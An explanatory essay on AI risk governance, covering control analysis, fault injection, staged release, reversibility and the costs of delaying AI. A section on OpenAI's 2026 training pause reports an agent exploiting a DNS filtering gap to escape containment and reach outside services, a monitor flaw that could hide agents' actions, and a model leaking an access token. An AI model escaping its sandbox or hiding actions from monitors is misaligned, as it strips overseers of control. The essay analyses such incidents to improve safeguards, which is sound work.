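Engineers in aviation and other dangerous industries have long tried to find harmful interactions before they happen. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains that studying each agent on its own is not enough, because when agents interact, known failures can become more or less common and new kinds of failure can appear.

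One method designed for this problem is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Most older methods look for parts that might break, while STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even if every part works as intended. A small hospital network can illustrate STPA's four steps.

The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Here the loss is a patient's death, and the dangerous condition is that a patient on a ward is getting worse and nobody notices.

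Next they draw a diagram of who controls what, and what information comes back. Bedside monitors send readings to a risk model. The model sends a score to a bed agent, which orders patient transfers into and out of intensive care. A senior nurse sees each order and can cancel it.

Then they take each order and ask how it could be dangerous. STPA provides four prompts:

| Prompt | Example from the bed agent |
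|---|---|
| Nobody gives the order when it is needed | The agent leaves a worsening patient on an ordinary ward |
| Someone gives the order when it is unsafe | The agent moves an unstable patient out of intensive care |
| The order comes too early, too late or in the wrong sequence | The agent moves a patient before the new bed has a monitor |
| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent suspends all moves during a power cut and does not resume them afterwards |

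Finally, the analysts look for ways each of these could happen. Intensive care measures blood pressure continuously, while the ordinary ward measures it every four hours. If the risk model treats a lack of bad readings as a good sign, a patient's risk score will fall after the move because blood pressure is measured less often. The bed agent may then move the patient to a ward with even fewer checks, and the nurse, seeing a low score, has no reason to object.

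No component has failed here, so looking for broken parts would not reveal the problem. The hospital can fix it simply by attaching the age of the latest reading to every score and forbidding the agent to move any patient whose readings are out of date.

STPA has a promising but limited record. Leveson and John Thomas report in the method's handbook that the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, had experts apply several methods to the design of a real nuclear plant. The experts did not know that an accident had already happened with this design, and only STPA revealed the accident scenario. This is a single comparison, reported by people who promote the method, and it involved a plant whose control rules had been written down by engineers.

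STPA depends on a complete diagram. If the bed office uses the risk scores without telling anyone, that use won't appear in the diagram, and the analysts won't ask about it. STPA also gives no probabilities, so it can produce a long list of dangers without showing which are likely, though a risk filter could help rank them. Analysts can ask what would happen if a learned model misread a missing value, but they may not be able to tell whether it does.

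### Running the network on a computer

A hospital can use a simulation to answer some of the questions that a diagram leaves open. It could build a computer model of its wards, patients and programs, run it for a thousand simulated winters and see how often all the intensive care beds fill up. It could then double the number of patients or connect another program. Simulation is a good way to look for thresholds, because the hospital can safely push a simulated network past the point where R reaches 1.

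A simulation leaves out whatever its builders did not know or thought unimportant. The hospital's simulation would include the bed agent's written rules but perhaps not the nurse's habit of approving every order after midnight. Such omissions are also why one safeguard in the British trials of Tortus did much better in virtual tests than in realistic conditions.

Researchers have had more success comparing designs for teams of AI agents than forecasting exactly how a team will perform. Kim, Gu and colleagues built a statistical model that picked the best arrangement of agents in 87% of held-out cases, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in how many tasks the agents solved. A hospital could reasonably use such a model to choose between two designs, but not to promise that the chosen one will fail less than once a year.

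In Anthropic's security tests, models were supposed to be acting in a simulation, but their actions had real effects because someone had set up the simulation wrongly. A simulation of a dangerous system therefore needs a barrier that still works if the simulation is misconfigured.

### Causing faults on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to see what happens. A tester might change a blood test result, delay a message by an hour or give one agent a false report, then follow the consequences through the network.

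This makes it possible to estimate R. If the hospital injects 200 faults and finds that they directly cause 60 others, R is about 0.3, and each injected fault leads to about 1.4 faults in total, including itself. The estimate applies only to the conditions of the test. On a busy day, when staff have less time to question odd results, the same 200 faults might cause 220 others. R would then be 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1, even though the software had not changed.

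Fault injection is especially useful for AI agents because their failures are often silent. *MAESTRO* reports that faulty runs often finish without an error message, and that the language models used to diagnose them sometimes disagree. A tester who has planted the fault already knows the cause. Researchers have used these known causes to train diagnostic tools. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), one such tool, AgenTracer, learned to trace failures by training on logs in which researchers had planted faults or replayed the run with a change.

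For years, the streaming company Netflix has run a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off the company's servers at random, so engineers have to build services that survive the loss of a server. In September 2014, Amazon had to restart many of the machines that Netflix rents. Netflix reported that 218 of its more than 2,700 database servers restarted and 22 failed to come back, but its service stayed up.

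A failed server is easy to notice and replace, but a model that gives a plausible wrong answer keeps running, and a backup copy of it will give the same answer. Netflix's success is therefore good evidence that fault injection works for outages, but much weaker evidence that it works for plausible wrong answers. Testers can also inject only the faults they think of. For example, nobody would have tested whether a model could pass on a preference for owls through a list of numbers before researchers discovered that this can happen.

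Netflix could test its live service by injecting faults because the worst likely outcome was an interrupted film. Injecting faults into a hospital's live systems would put patients at risk, so the hospital would have to use old records or a copy of the network.

### Releasing a system in stages

Real use reveals what the other methods leave out, such as forgotten users and tired nurses. In a staged release, a developer gives a system to a small group first and expands only if nothing goes wrong. This approach has a strong record for faults that appear immediately. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate 8.5 million computers had already crashed. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of its customers first, it would probably have noticed the problem after about 85,000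 crashes. The company has since promised to release such updates in stages.

A small first stage is much worse at revealing problems between systems than problems within a single system. For example, hospitals might use AI agents to arrange patient transfers, and two agents might sometimes keep passing the same patient back and forth. If a random 1% of hospitals have an agent, both hospitals will have one in only 1 in 10,000 transfers (0.01 × 0.01). At 10% of hospitals, this rises to 1 in 100, and at 50%, to 1 in 4. Going from 1% to 50% multiplies the number of hospitals with agents by 50, but it multiplies the share of transfers in which agents can interfere with each other by 2,500. A trial at 1% could therefore look perfectly safe while providing almost no evidence about this risk.

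The developer can largely avoid the problem by first giving the agent to every hospital in one small region. Nearly all transfers within the region will then be between agents, while the rest of the country is unaffected. Patients in that region face a higher risk than they would in a scattered trial of the same size, so the hospitals there need more staff to watch the transfers and a way to arrange them by hand.

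Staged release also works poorly for slow harms, since each stage may end before the harm appears. Running old and new versions together can itself cause trouble, as it did at Knight Capital, where one of eight servers was still running old code. A developer also has to decide in advance what results would make it stop the release, because a company that has already announced a national launch will be tempted to explain away an awkward result from the first region.

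The methods work best together because each can supply what another lacks. A developer can use an STPA diagram to choose which faults to inject, use the results to give a simulation realistic numbers, and use the simulation to estimate how large the first region must be for dangerous interactions to show up. The developer should then add anything unexpected that happens in that region to the diagram before moving on to the next region.

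## Whether harm from AI can be stopped and undone

A developer who releases a system one region at a time assumes they can stop after a bad result and repair the damage. Much of the dispute over precaution depends on whether that is possible. Waiting for evidence of harm is reckless unless people can notice the harm, halt it and repair the damage in time.

### Noticing, halting and repairing

Any one of these three can fail while the others work. A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In 1961 doctors linked it to birth defects, and the company withdrew it within weeks. Halting worked, but by then the drug had harmed more than 10,000 babies, according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025). A hospital could have immediately switched off the American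 health program that favoured white patients, but the patients the program passed over had no way of noticing.

If a system does harm at a steady rate, then

lasting harm = r × (t₁ + t₂) × (1 − f)

Here r is the harm per day, t₁ is the time people take to notice it, t₂ is the time they take to halt it, and f is the share of the damage they can repair.

Suppose a pharmacy chain's AI agent makes dosing mistakes that harm 10 patients a day. Staff take 20 days to notice and one day to switch the agent off, and 90% of the patients recover fully. That leaves 10 × 21 × 0.1 = 21 patients with lasting harm. An instant off switch would spare one of them, while noticing in 10 days would spare ten. If the harm spreads, the number of patients harmed each day grows, so delay is worse. In the case of ruin, society can repair none of the harm, so only prevention helps.

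### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in 1980 why people often act too late. Eguiluz and colleagues quote his summary: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and once the need is apparent, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming".

Leaded petrol shows that a harmful product can take decades to withdraw once industries depend on it. American companies began selling it in 1923, and carmakers and refiners designed engines and fuels around it. The United States did not completely ban it for road vehicles until 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

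Leaded gasoline fits the first half of the dilemma less well, because people did foresee the danger. Public health scientists gave warnings in 1925, and the manufacturer suspended sales. A government committee then studied the question for some months, which was too short a time to reveal the effects of a slow poison. It found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. So the dilemma exaggerates how little people know at the start, and people sometimes use it as an excuse to ignore those who do know.

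A technology can also be changed long after it is established. Eguiluz and colleagues report that an airline passenger's chance of a fatal accident on each departure fell from 1 in 25,000 in the United States or Canada in 1959 to about 1 in 29 million in the United States or the EU in recent years. They attribute much of this to regulation, though better engines and instruments also helped. Plane crashes are easy to notice, regulators can ground a model of aircraft, and investigators usually find the cause. An AI system that sorts job applicants has none of these advantages unless someone builds in ways to notice harm, stop the system and find the cause.

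Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. He advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can find and correct easily. Mistakes in an AI system are harder to correct when nobody can recall its copies, or when organisations can no longer manage without it.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A company that keeps a model's parameters, also called its weights, on its own servers can change or withdraw the model for everyone, but it cannot do so once other people have downloaded the weights.

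In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but anyone who wanted the model could still find it.

How much harm a developer can prevent by deleting copies of a released model depends on how many copies it takes to do harm. Suppose a million people download a model and the developer gets 99.9% of the copies deleted, which is far better than anyone could expect. A thousand copies remain. If the model gives poor tax advice, the developer has prevented nearly all further harm. But if it can help someone make a contagious virus, a thousand copies may be as dangerous as a million, because it takes only one user to make the virus.

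Safeguards do not solve this problem, since anyone who has the model's weights can remove the safeguards by training it further. The developer also cannot force an improved version on people who prefer the old one. The problem eases a little over time, because very large models need expensive computers and most users eventually move to something better, but a malicious user has no reason to delete a model that still works.

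### Dependence on a system with an off switch

Social reasons can make a hosted model just as hard to withdraw. OpenAI faced no technical obstacle when it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. But users complained, some because they had grown attached to the model, and OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days.

Dependence is more serious in an institution. Suppose a hospital has ten schedulers who each arrange 100 appointments a day. It buys an AI agent to do this work and keeps only three schedulers. A year later, the hospital discovers that the agent is double-booking cancer patients and switches it off. The three schedulers can arrange 300 appointments a day, leaving 700 unarranged. If hiring and training seven more people takes 60 working days, the backlog reaches 42,000 appointments. A manager who foresees this may well leave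 the faulty agent running.

If the hospital had kept six schedulers, the backlog would have grown by 400 a day instead of 700, and the hospital would have needed fewer recruits. It could also practise working without the agent for a day every few months to see how dependent it had become. Both precautions cost money, and the six salaries would cancel out much of what the agent saves.

Eguiluz and colleagues warn that automated systems in welfare, credit and policing are hard to scrutinize once institutions have built them into their routines. But the Dutch government stopped using one of their examples, the welfare fraud detection system SyRI, after a court ruled in 2020 that it violated human rights. They add that the case led to the government's resignation, but the government resigned over a separate scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare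 benefit fraud. Officials could stop those accusations far more easily than they could make amends, because repaying money doesn't give families back the years they spent in debt.

### Five seconds in May 2010

Fast automated systems need a fast way to stop. On 6 May 2010 the American stock market fell sharply and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. According to a joint report by the two federal market regulators, an investment firm had set a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures, which are contracts tied to the value of shares. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

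The price of the futures fell more than 5% in under five minutes. Then the exchange's computers automatically paused trading in them for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

All three conditions held here, at least roughly. The exchange's software detected the danger, the pause interrupted the feedback, and much of the damage was repairable because the companies behind the shares were worth the same as before. But the pause did not cover individual shares, some of which later traded for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those just beforehand, so an investor who had sold at half price fell short of the threshold and lost the money.

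The pause probably caused prices to recover, since the timing matches to the second, but this does not prove it. Pauses can also do harm, because stopping one part of a connected system can deprive other parts of information they need. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times under rules introduced after the 2010 crash. Traders then struggled to value funds that held the halted shares.

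### OpenAI's pause and its halt system

In 2026 OpenAI had to stop one of its own models. On 20 September the model, an AI agent in training, was working on a search task and had been given access only to a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot.

In one incident at OpenAI, monitoring worked well but the automatic shutdown failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

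Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet. The company stopped the affected run, then decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, and said it expected to have to pause again.

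OpenAI later said the pause in training lasted from 20 September to 1 October. During that time, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This is some evidence against the claim that restrictions only prevent people from learning, because OpenAI learned of flaws during the pause that it had not known about while training at full speed.

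OpenAI has also built a central halt system. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system itself fails. The second feature is at least as important as the first, because the problem in September was a broken stop mechanism. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the system acts on the computers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no way to stop.

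The September run lasted up to 168 minutes after the agent got out (15 + 3 + 150). With a 35-second halt and an immediate decision, it would have lasted less than 19 minutes. Nearly all of that time would have been spent noticing the escape, so shortening it further depends on better monitoring, which is a harder problem. BNN Bloomberg reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

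Halting a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. TechSpot mentions an OpenAI model that published a researcher's access token, a kind of password, on a public website. The token's owner can't undo the exposure but can cancel the token and get a new one, which patients can't do with leaked medical records.

OpenAI could pause for eleven days partly because the models were still in training and few outsiders depended on them. Switching ChatGPT off for that long would be far more disruptive. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI describes a model's move from sealed research to use by its staff as a major change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet and the company's messages and source code.

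### The PHP flaws of October 2026

People sometimes have to take precautions before they know whether anyone will do harm. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, explains that in 2024 researchers noticed several bugs in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Nobody could see a way to exploit them, so the bugs stayed. In 2026 another team, with help from AI, worked out how to use them to take over a server.

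This closely fits Collingridge's dilemma. The maintainers could have fixed the bugs quietly in 2024 but saw no pressing need. By October 2026 the need was obvious, and a large part of the web had to update at once.

PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October. Britain's cybersecurity agency told organisations to install them immediately, or to consider taking their systems offline if they couldn't, according to Heaton (2026), in *Your website probably runs PHP. Get it patched today*. Some websites and banks in Japan limited access or went offline as a precaution. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first known attempt to 17 October, so a site that installed the fix or went offline on the 21st might already have been broken into.

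The feared wave of break-ins did not arrive, though some attacks succeeded. On 22 October, German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none of the millions of attempts had worked so far (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no mass exploitation. Two days later, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, described attacks in four countries that had compromised 24 firewalls.

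### Why a successful precaution can look needless

Whittaker wrote that a wave of mass hacks had been "largely averted". In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. The lack of mass hacks is consistent with both, because the closures and fixes may have kept attackers out, or hardly any attackers might have succeeded anyway.

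Suppose that before the closures there was a probability p that a mass attack would succeed if nobody acted, and that the precautions had a chance s of preventing it. If no mass attack follows, the probability that one would otherwise have succeeded is

ps / (ps + 1 − p)

With p at 50% and s at 90%, the answer is 47%, so days without an attack have barely changed the estimate. If the precautions are certain to work, the answer is exactly 50%, and people learn nothing from the absence of an attack. That absence settles the matter only if people do nothing (s = 0). People therefore learn less from a precaution's success when the precaution is more effective.

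To judge whether the precautions worked, people need to compare protected sites with unprotected ones. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP, according to Arghire. If attackers broke into 5% of the unprotected sites and almost none of the protected ones, the precautions probably worked. If they broke into neither, most of the closures were probably unnecessary. This comparison can still mislead, because attackers may prefer banks to hobby sites, and banks are more likely to take precautions. Decoy servers give better evidence, since researchers can make them identical except for the fix. A regulator could test AI the same way, by letting some hospitals run a restricted system on artificial patients without the restriction and seeing what goes wrong.

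For PHP, the failed attempts suggest that many sites could safely have stayed open while they installed the fix, but their owners did not know that on 21 October. Closing was reasonable given the information available, and it cost relatively little because a company could reopen the next day. A company that would lose $20,000 by closing for an evening and $2 million in a break-in should close if doing so lowers the chance of a break-in by more than one percentage point.

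### Which deployments people can reverse

Whether people can reverse a deployment depends more on where the model runs and who relies on it than on how it was trained.

| Deployment | Can its operator halt it? | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Training or testing in a sealed environment | Yes, within seconds if the stop mechanism works | Little, unless the model got out |
| A hosted model whose users have kept an alternative | Yes | Past mistakes, some of them repairable |
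| A hosted model that has replaced the staff who did the work | Technically yes, but the service stops too | A backlog and lost skills |
| An agent that acts on other organisations' systems | Yes, but not what it has set in motion | Leaked data, false reports and payments, only some of which people can reverse |
| Weights that anyone can download | No | Every copy that people keep |

Allowing hosted models by default is reasonable, provided that someone watches for harm that users would not notice themselves. For downloadable weights, the evidence about dangerous abilities has to come before release. A developer can release a hosted model's weights later but cannot recall them once people have downloaded them, so hosting the model first keeps both choices open.

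## Whether precaution delays beneficial uses of machine learning, and at what cost

Keeping a choice open can still be a mistake if people suffer in the meantime without a system that would have helped them. Critics often say that precaution leads to deaths by delaying useful technology. This complaint combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
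| Precaution delays deployment | Launch dates with and without a precautionary rule, for products that companies were otherwise ready to sell |
| The delay makes people worse off | Results from ordinary use, compared with whatever people rely on while they wait |
| People lose more from the delay than from the harm it prevents | Estimates of both, including harm that never happened because officials held the system back |

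A company may launch a product a year late in Europe, but Europeans lose little if they already have something just as good. Even if they lose a lot, the delay may have prevented greater harm.

The balance also depends on what people learn while they wait. Suppose a system would prevent b deaths a year and cause h deaths a year, and officials delay it by T years for testing. The delay costs T × (b − h) lives. If the testing reveals a fault that would have killed d people a year for L years before anyone fixed it, the testing saves L × d lives. The delay is worthwhile if

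L × d > T × (b − h)

For example, a program that reads brain scans might prevent five deaths a year and cause one, so delaying it by a year would lead to four more deaths. Testing during that year might reveal a fault that would have caused one death every two years. If doctors would have taken ten years to find the fault in ordinary use, the testing saves five lives, one more than the delay lost, and the delay was just worth it. If they would have found it in two years, the testing saves only one life, and the hospital should have started sooner.

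### Driverless cars

The best-known estimate of the lives lost by waiting is a forecast from 2017. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, modelled what would happen if governments allowed self-driving cars that were only 10% safer than the average human driver, rather than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The model covered 500 scenarios, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in nearly all of them. The difference could be thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

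The forecast is so high partly because so many people die on the roads. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* cites an estimate of 35,200 American road deaths in 2015 from Mark Rosekind, who then led the federal road safety agency. If cars that were 10% safer had done half of the driving, about 1,760 fewer people would have died that year. Kalra and Groves also expected the cars to improve faster once they were on the road. But nobody in 2017 knew how quickly people would adopt the cars or how quickly they would improve, so the forecast shows what early permission might achieve under certain assumptions.

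There is now evidence about how safe driverless cars can be. Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas by June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
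| Someone is injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

These figures imply that if a city's officials postpone a service that would have replaced 100 million miles of human driving, there will be about 20 extra crashes with serious injuries and 310 extra crashes with any injury. That is a lot of harm to accept for the sake of paperwork, and officials would need strong evidence of some other danger to justify it.

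Waymo produced this comparison itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal government, so other researchers can check them. Officials estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and Waymo raised the injury rate for human drivers accordingly. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo did not correct the human rate for serious injuries, so the comparison may understate its advantage there.

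Other limits are harder to correct. The human rates exclude motorways, and the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, as Quartz (2026) notes. The figures also show little about deaths, the subject of RAND's forecast. American drivers kill slightly more than one person per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the whole distance Waymo's cars have driven.

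Waymo is also the company that succeeded, so judging driverless cars only by its record leaves out the companies that a cautious regulator was right to worry about. In October 2023, a driverless car from its rival Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just hit, and dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the business.

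Waymo's safety record is a strong argument against making the company wait until its cars are perfect. It is weaker support for allowing any car that its maker believes to be 10% safer, because Waymo's cars did far better than that and the company expanded city by city. Much of the wait since 2017 also came from engineering rather than regulation, since companies needed years to build a car that could drive itself at all.

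### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

In medicine, a randomised trial can measure what patients lose when the use of AI is delayed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Some women had their X-rays read with the help of AI, and the others had theirs read by two radiologists without it. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant and may be due to chance.

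Finding more cancers does not always help patients. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and a woman who has one may have unnecessary surgery. A fall in the number of cancers that appear between screenings would be better evidence that the AI finds dangerous ones in time than a rise in the number found at screening.

In an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The difference was just short of statistical significance. If screening without AI found 73.8% of cancers, about 1.8 per 1,000 women appeared between screenings, and a 12% reduction would prevent about 0.2 of those. By this rough calculation, in a country that screens a million women a year, AI would find about 1,000 more cancers at screening, but only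 about 200 fewer women would discover a cancer between screenings. The other 800 or so may be cancers that doctors would have found at the next screening or that would never have done any harm.

So a year's delay in that country would postpone up to 1,000 diagnoses, but nobody yet knows how many lives would be lost. Interim results had also shown that the AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer, so a country short of radiologists would lose more by waiting.

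Testing a system does not have to mean withholding it from everyone. The trial took nearly five years from its first patient to its full results, but half of the women received the AI reading from the start, and the interim results gave other hospitals a reason to begin using AI carefully well before the end.

### A sepsis model that spread before outsiders tested it

Hospitals can also adopt models too quickly. In 2018 Epic, an American company that sells software for patient records, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Three years later, researchers at the University of Michigan published the best-known outside test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Based on their results, if 70 of a hospital's 1,000 patients developed sepsis, the model would flag about 180 patients. Only about 23 of them would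 have sepsis, and the model would miss the other 47 patients who did.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports outside tests of Epic's model that compared its scores for two random patients, one who developed sepsis and one who did not. The chance that the patient who developed sepsis had the higher score ranged from 47%, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 83%.

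The model probably performed poorly in part because it used antibiotic prescriptions as a clue. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model was partly predicting what they had noticed. The prescriptions were similar to the false cues in the X-ray studies, although Epic's model was much simpler than a foundation model and had learned from labelled cases.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It didn't have the first version's design faults, and hospitals could train it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, with each version's alert level set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

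| Result, lowest to highest of the four systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without | 65–84% | 82–92% |
| Share of patients with an alert who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version was better at every site, but at least 74 of every 100 patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Hospitals also can't copy each other's settings, because the score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another. A hospital that copied the higher setting might miss many patients. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice to leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. That removed 10 to 30% of sepsis cases, including some that developed fastest.

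A good sepsis model could be very valuable because each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in deaths, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The second version's correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first acted against sepsis. But nobody has shown that these alerts save lives, and the outside tests of the first version did not count deaths from missed cases. The evidence shows that hospitals adopted a weak product too early, but not how much harm that did.

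Testing the model first would have caused only a short delay. A hospital can have a model score patients without sending alerts, then compare the scores with what happened to the patients. At the University of Michigan, Wong and colleagues recorded 1,345 cases of sepsis in four months. From a four-month test in 2018, hospitals could have learned what they found out three years later.

A hospital also can't count on correcting mistakes after release. More than 100 organisations still used the first version in August 2025, nearly three years after Epic had released a better one. L in the earlier formula can therefore be long even when readers of medical journals know about the fault.

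### What happened to apps after the EU's privacy law

The Swedish trial and the sepsis tests don't show whether rules slow companies down. Economists have looked for this effect in the market for phone apps after May 2018, when the EU began to enforce its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how companies use personal data.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much, so the missing apps included some good ones. Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose about 32% of the value they get from apps beyond what they pay.

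Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns, computer scientists at Oxford, dispute the cause in *Response* (2022). They point out that Google was clearing old and low-quality apps out of its store at the same time. The store lost more than 116,000 apps in a single day, more than a month before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, showed no such sudden fall. It had been shrinking since 2016 and continued to shrink at a similar rate.

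The comparison with Apple seriously weakens the claim that the law removed a third of all apps, but it doesn't show that the law had no effect. Google removed some apps because they had no privacy policy, and it may have been stricter about this because the law was coming. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed, which Google's removal of apps doesn't explain.

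The survey covered only developers who were still in business, so it missed any whom the law may have driven out. It also relied on what developers said about a law that many of them found burdensome.

A rule can also make people more willing to try new products. *Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation*, a study of Apple's app store over 26 months, found that foreign apps became more common among the top performers in EU countries after the law took effect. The researchers think the law reassured customers who would otherwise have distrusted unfamiliar foreign companies.

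Together, these studies make it likely that the law kept some useful apps off the market, though probably far fewer than a third. They do not show that the law did more harm than good. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that they put a value on the apps consumers lost but not on the privacy consumers gained.

### Late AI launches in Europe

The most complete evidence on AI models comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

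There are 68 cases if the EU and the UK are counted separately. The researchers attribute 56 of them mainly to regulation and 9 to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or a product that did not yet work in the local languages. They call the attribution tentative because they had to rely on public sources. Those sources may be misleading, since a company that isn't ready to launch has an obvious reason to blame the law in public.

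Comparing the EU with the UK is more informative than relying on what companies say. The two have similar data protection laws, yet delays were more common in the EU. GovAI attributes this to EU regulators enforcing the rules more aggressively and taking longer to explain how the rules apply to training a model on personal data. If this is right, answering companies' questions sooner could avoid some of the delay in Europe without weakening the law.

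Some of the delays were short or partial. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then the most capable model available, but developers in Europe could build on the model from the first day. Delays have also become rarer, and from January to May 2026 there were none for models that companies released to the general public. By then some of the most advanced models were open only to selected organisations, and US export controls had led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. GovAI suggests that American security policy may now be a greater obstacle for Europeans than European regulation.

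GovAI's study measured when models were released, not how many people or companies used them. It therefore does not support the conclusion that Markeviciute (2026), writing for Euronews, drew from it, that data protection rules are "stalling AI adoption". The researchers also found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had caused any delay, though Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that this could change as officials begin to enforce the Act.

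Smaller companies also report delays. In a survey by The App Association, nearly 60% of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed a product, compared with 44% of small American ones, according to Jones (2025), in *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*. The difference of about 16 percentage points is a better guide to the effect of Europe's stricter rules than the 60%. The App Association is a trade group that opposes such rules, so it is not a neutral source.

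### When a company chooses to wait

It can be hard to tell whether a law or a company's own decision has delayed a product. In June 2026 Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology companies to give rivals equal access to their platforms. Apple said the EU's reading of the law would force it to give other companies' assistants direct access to users' data without essential protections. A European Commission spokesman replied that "absolutely nothing" in the law prevented the launch, and that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*).

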